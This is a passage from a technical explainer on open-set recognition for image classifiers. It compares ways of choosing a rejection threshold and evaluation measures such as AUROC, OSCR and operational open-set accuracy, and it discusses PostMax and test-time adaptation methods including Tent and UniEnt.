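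*Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that methods such as SIRC consider the known and novel distributions separately and then combine them in one score. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) similarly criticizes how Xia and Bouganis evaluated SIRC, and calls for tests of the whole system on mixed inputs. This criticism is only partly fair, because Xia and Bouganis also measured selective risk on mixtures with different shares of novel pictures. MSP did best when mistakes on known classes made up most of the risk, and SIRC improved on MSP most consistently in the other cases.

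### Choosing a threshold

To choose a threshold, engineers need to estimate how many inputs will be novel and how much harm each kind of error does. We can compare the threshold in the bird example with a stricter one that accepts 80% of known photographs and 10% of novel ones if we assume that rejection is unrelated to correctness and that rejecting a photograph the classifier would have misnamed does no harm.

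| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost | 45 | 180 |
| Known birds accepted with a wrong name | 95 | 80 |
| Novel birds accepted | 80 | 20 |
| Total cost if each counts as 1 | 220 | 280 |
| Total cost if each novel bird counts as 5 | 540 | 360 |

The stricter threshold is better when accepting a novel bird is more than twice as bad as losing a correct answer. If all errors are equally bad, it is better when there are more than 400 novel photographs per 1,000 known ones. Both thresholds have the same AUROC because they belong to the same detector, so AUROC can't be used to choose between them. It also doesn't reflect how bad each kind of error is or what share of inputs are novel.

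The share of novel photographs affects the decision even for a single photograph. Suppose a certain kind of photograph is half as common among known birds as among novel ones. By the density rule above, the system should accept it if there is one novel photograph for every five known ones overall, and reject it if novel and known photographs are equally common.

Engineers who have only pictures of known classes can still limit the error rate on the pictures the network accepts. Jaeger and colleagues tested a procedure that accepts as many validation pictures as possible while keeping the error rate below a limit with a chosen probability. With a 15% limit on CIFAR-100, it worked on ordinary test pictures but began to fail on corrupted ones. It also can't limit errors on novel inputs, since the validation set contains none.

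### Testing the threshold as well as the score

An OSCR curve is more useful than AUROC here because it shows how many correct answers remain at each rate of accepted novel inputs. But to find the threshold for a chosen rate, engineers need novel examples, and researchers often take them from the test set itself. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, object that nobody can do this in practice. They propose a measure based on

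open-set accuracy = α × (share of known inputs accepted with the right label) + (1 − α) × (share of novel inputs rejected)

where α is usually the share of known inputs. In the example, the looser threshold gives (855 + 120)/1,200 = 81.3%, and the stricter one gives 75%, no better than accepting everything. Open-set accuracy gives no credit for rejecting known birds that the classifier would have misnamed.

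To measure *operational* open-set accuracy, engineers choose the threshold that works best on a validation set of known pictures and stand-in novel ones. They then test the system with that same threshold on other novel pictures, so the result also depends on how well the threshold suits them.

Cruz and colleagues also introduce PostMax, a post-hoc score that divides the highest logit by the length of the feature vector. In large ImageNet networks, they found that novel inputs have longer features than known ones, the reverse of the earlier finding. For one class, known pictures had an average feature length of 3.48, while novel pictures mistaken for that class averaged between 5.26 and 5.92. PostMax then fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the scores of correctly classified training pictures and uses it to turn each score into a probability. This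 conversion keeps the scores in the same order (apart from possible ties), so any gain in detection must come from dividing by the feature length.

With Hiera, an ImageNet vision transformer, PostMax beat MSP on all seven sets of novel images in the main test, but sometimes only slightly. On NINCO, a carefully checked set of novel classes, its AUROC was four points higher (87% against 83%), while its operational accuracy was only 0.1 points higher (74.0% against 73.9%).

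In another test, the stand-in pictures were easy and the real novel pictures were hard. PostMax again had the higher AUROC, 77% against 73%, but its operational accuracy was lower, 63.4% against 67.3%. Its better ranking didn't help because the threshold chosen in validation worked poorly in the test. The harder classes may not be the only reason, since the share of novel pictures also rose from half in validation to about 83% in the test.

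### Thresholds for networks that keep learning

Test-time adaptation adjusts a network's weights during use, without labels, to cope with changes such as blur or fog. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (June 2026), Li and Shelhamer tested several such methods on batches split evenly between corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and corrupted pictures of house numbers. One method, Tent, makes the network more confident about every input. UniEnt does this only for inputs that look known, and makes the network less confident about the rest.

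When Li and Shelhamer chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on known classes, the systems rejected almost no novel pictures. This is because a rejected known picture counts as an error, so a stricter threshold can never raise known-class accuracy. They also chose thresholds that gave the highest average of known-class accuracy and the share of novel pictures rejected.

| Method and score | Known-class accuracy, threshold tuned for it | Known-class accuracy, balanced threshold | Novel pictures rejected, balanced threshold |
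|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, entropy | 85.26% | 70.19% | 59.79% |
| UniEnt, entropy | 84.65% | 65.22% | 89.54% |
| UniEnt, MSP | 84.67% | 70.84% | 84.08% |

With UniEnt, rejecting most of the house numbers also lost between 14 and 19 correct answers per hundred known pictures. That may be worthwhile when half the inputs are novel. If only a tenth were novel and the rates stayed the same, UniEnt with MSP would handle 72.2% of all inputs correctly at the balanced threshold, and 76.2% if it accepted everything.

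Novel inputs can also make the classifier itself less accurate, because the network adapts to them too. Lowering the threshold can't recover the answers lost this way. Tent's accuracy was 87.9% when it received only known pictures and 85.3% when half were house numbers. The balanced threshold then removed another 15 points. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, UniEnt's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 32.4% as the novel share of each batch rose from a quarter to three quarters, perhaps partly because fewer known pictures remained to learn from.
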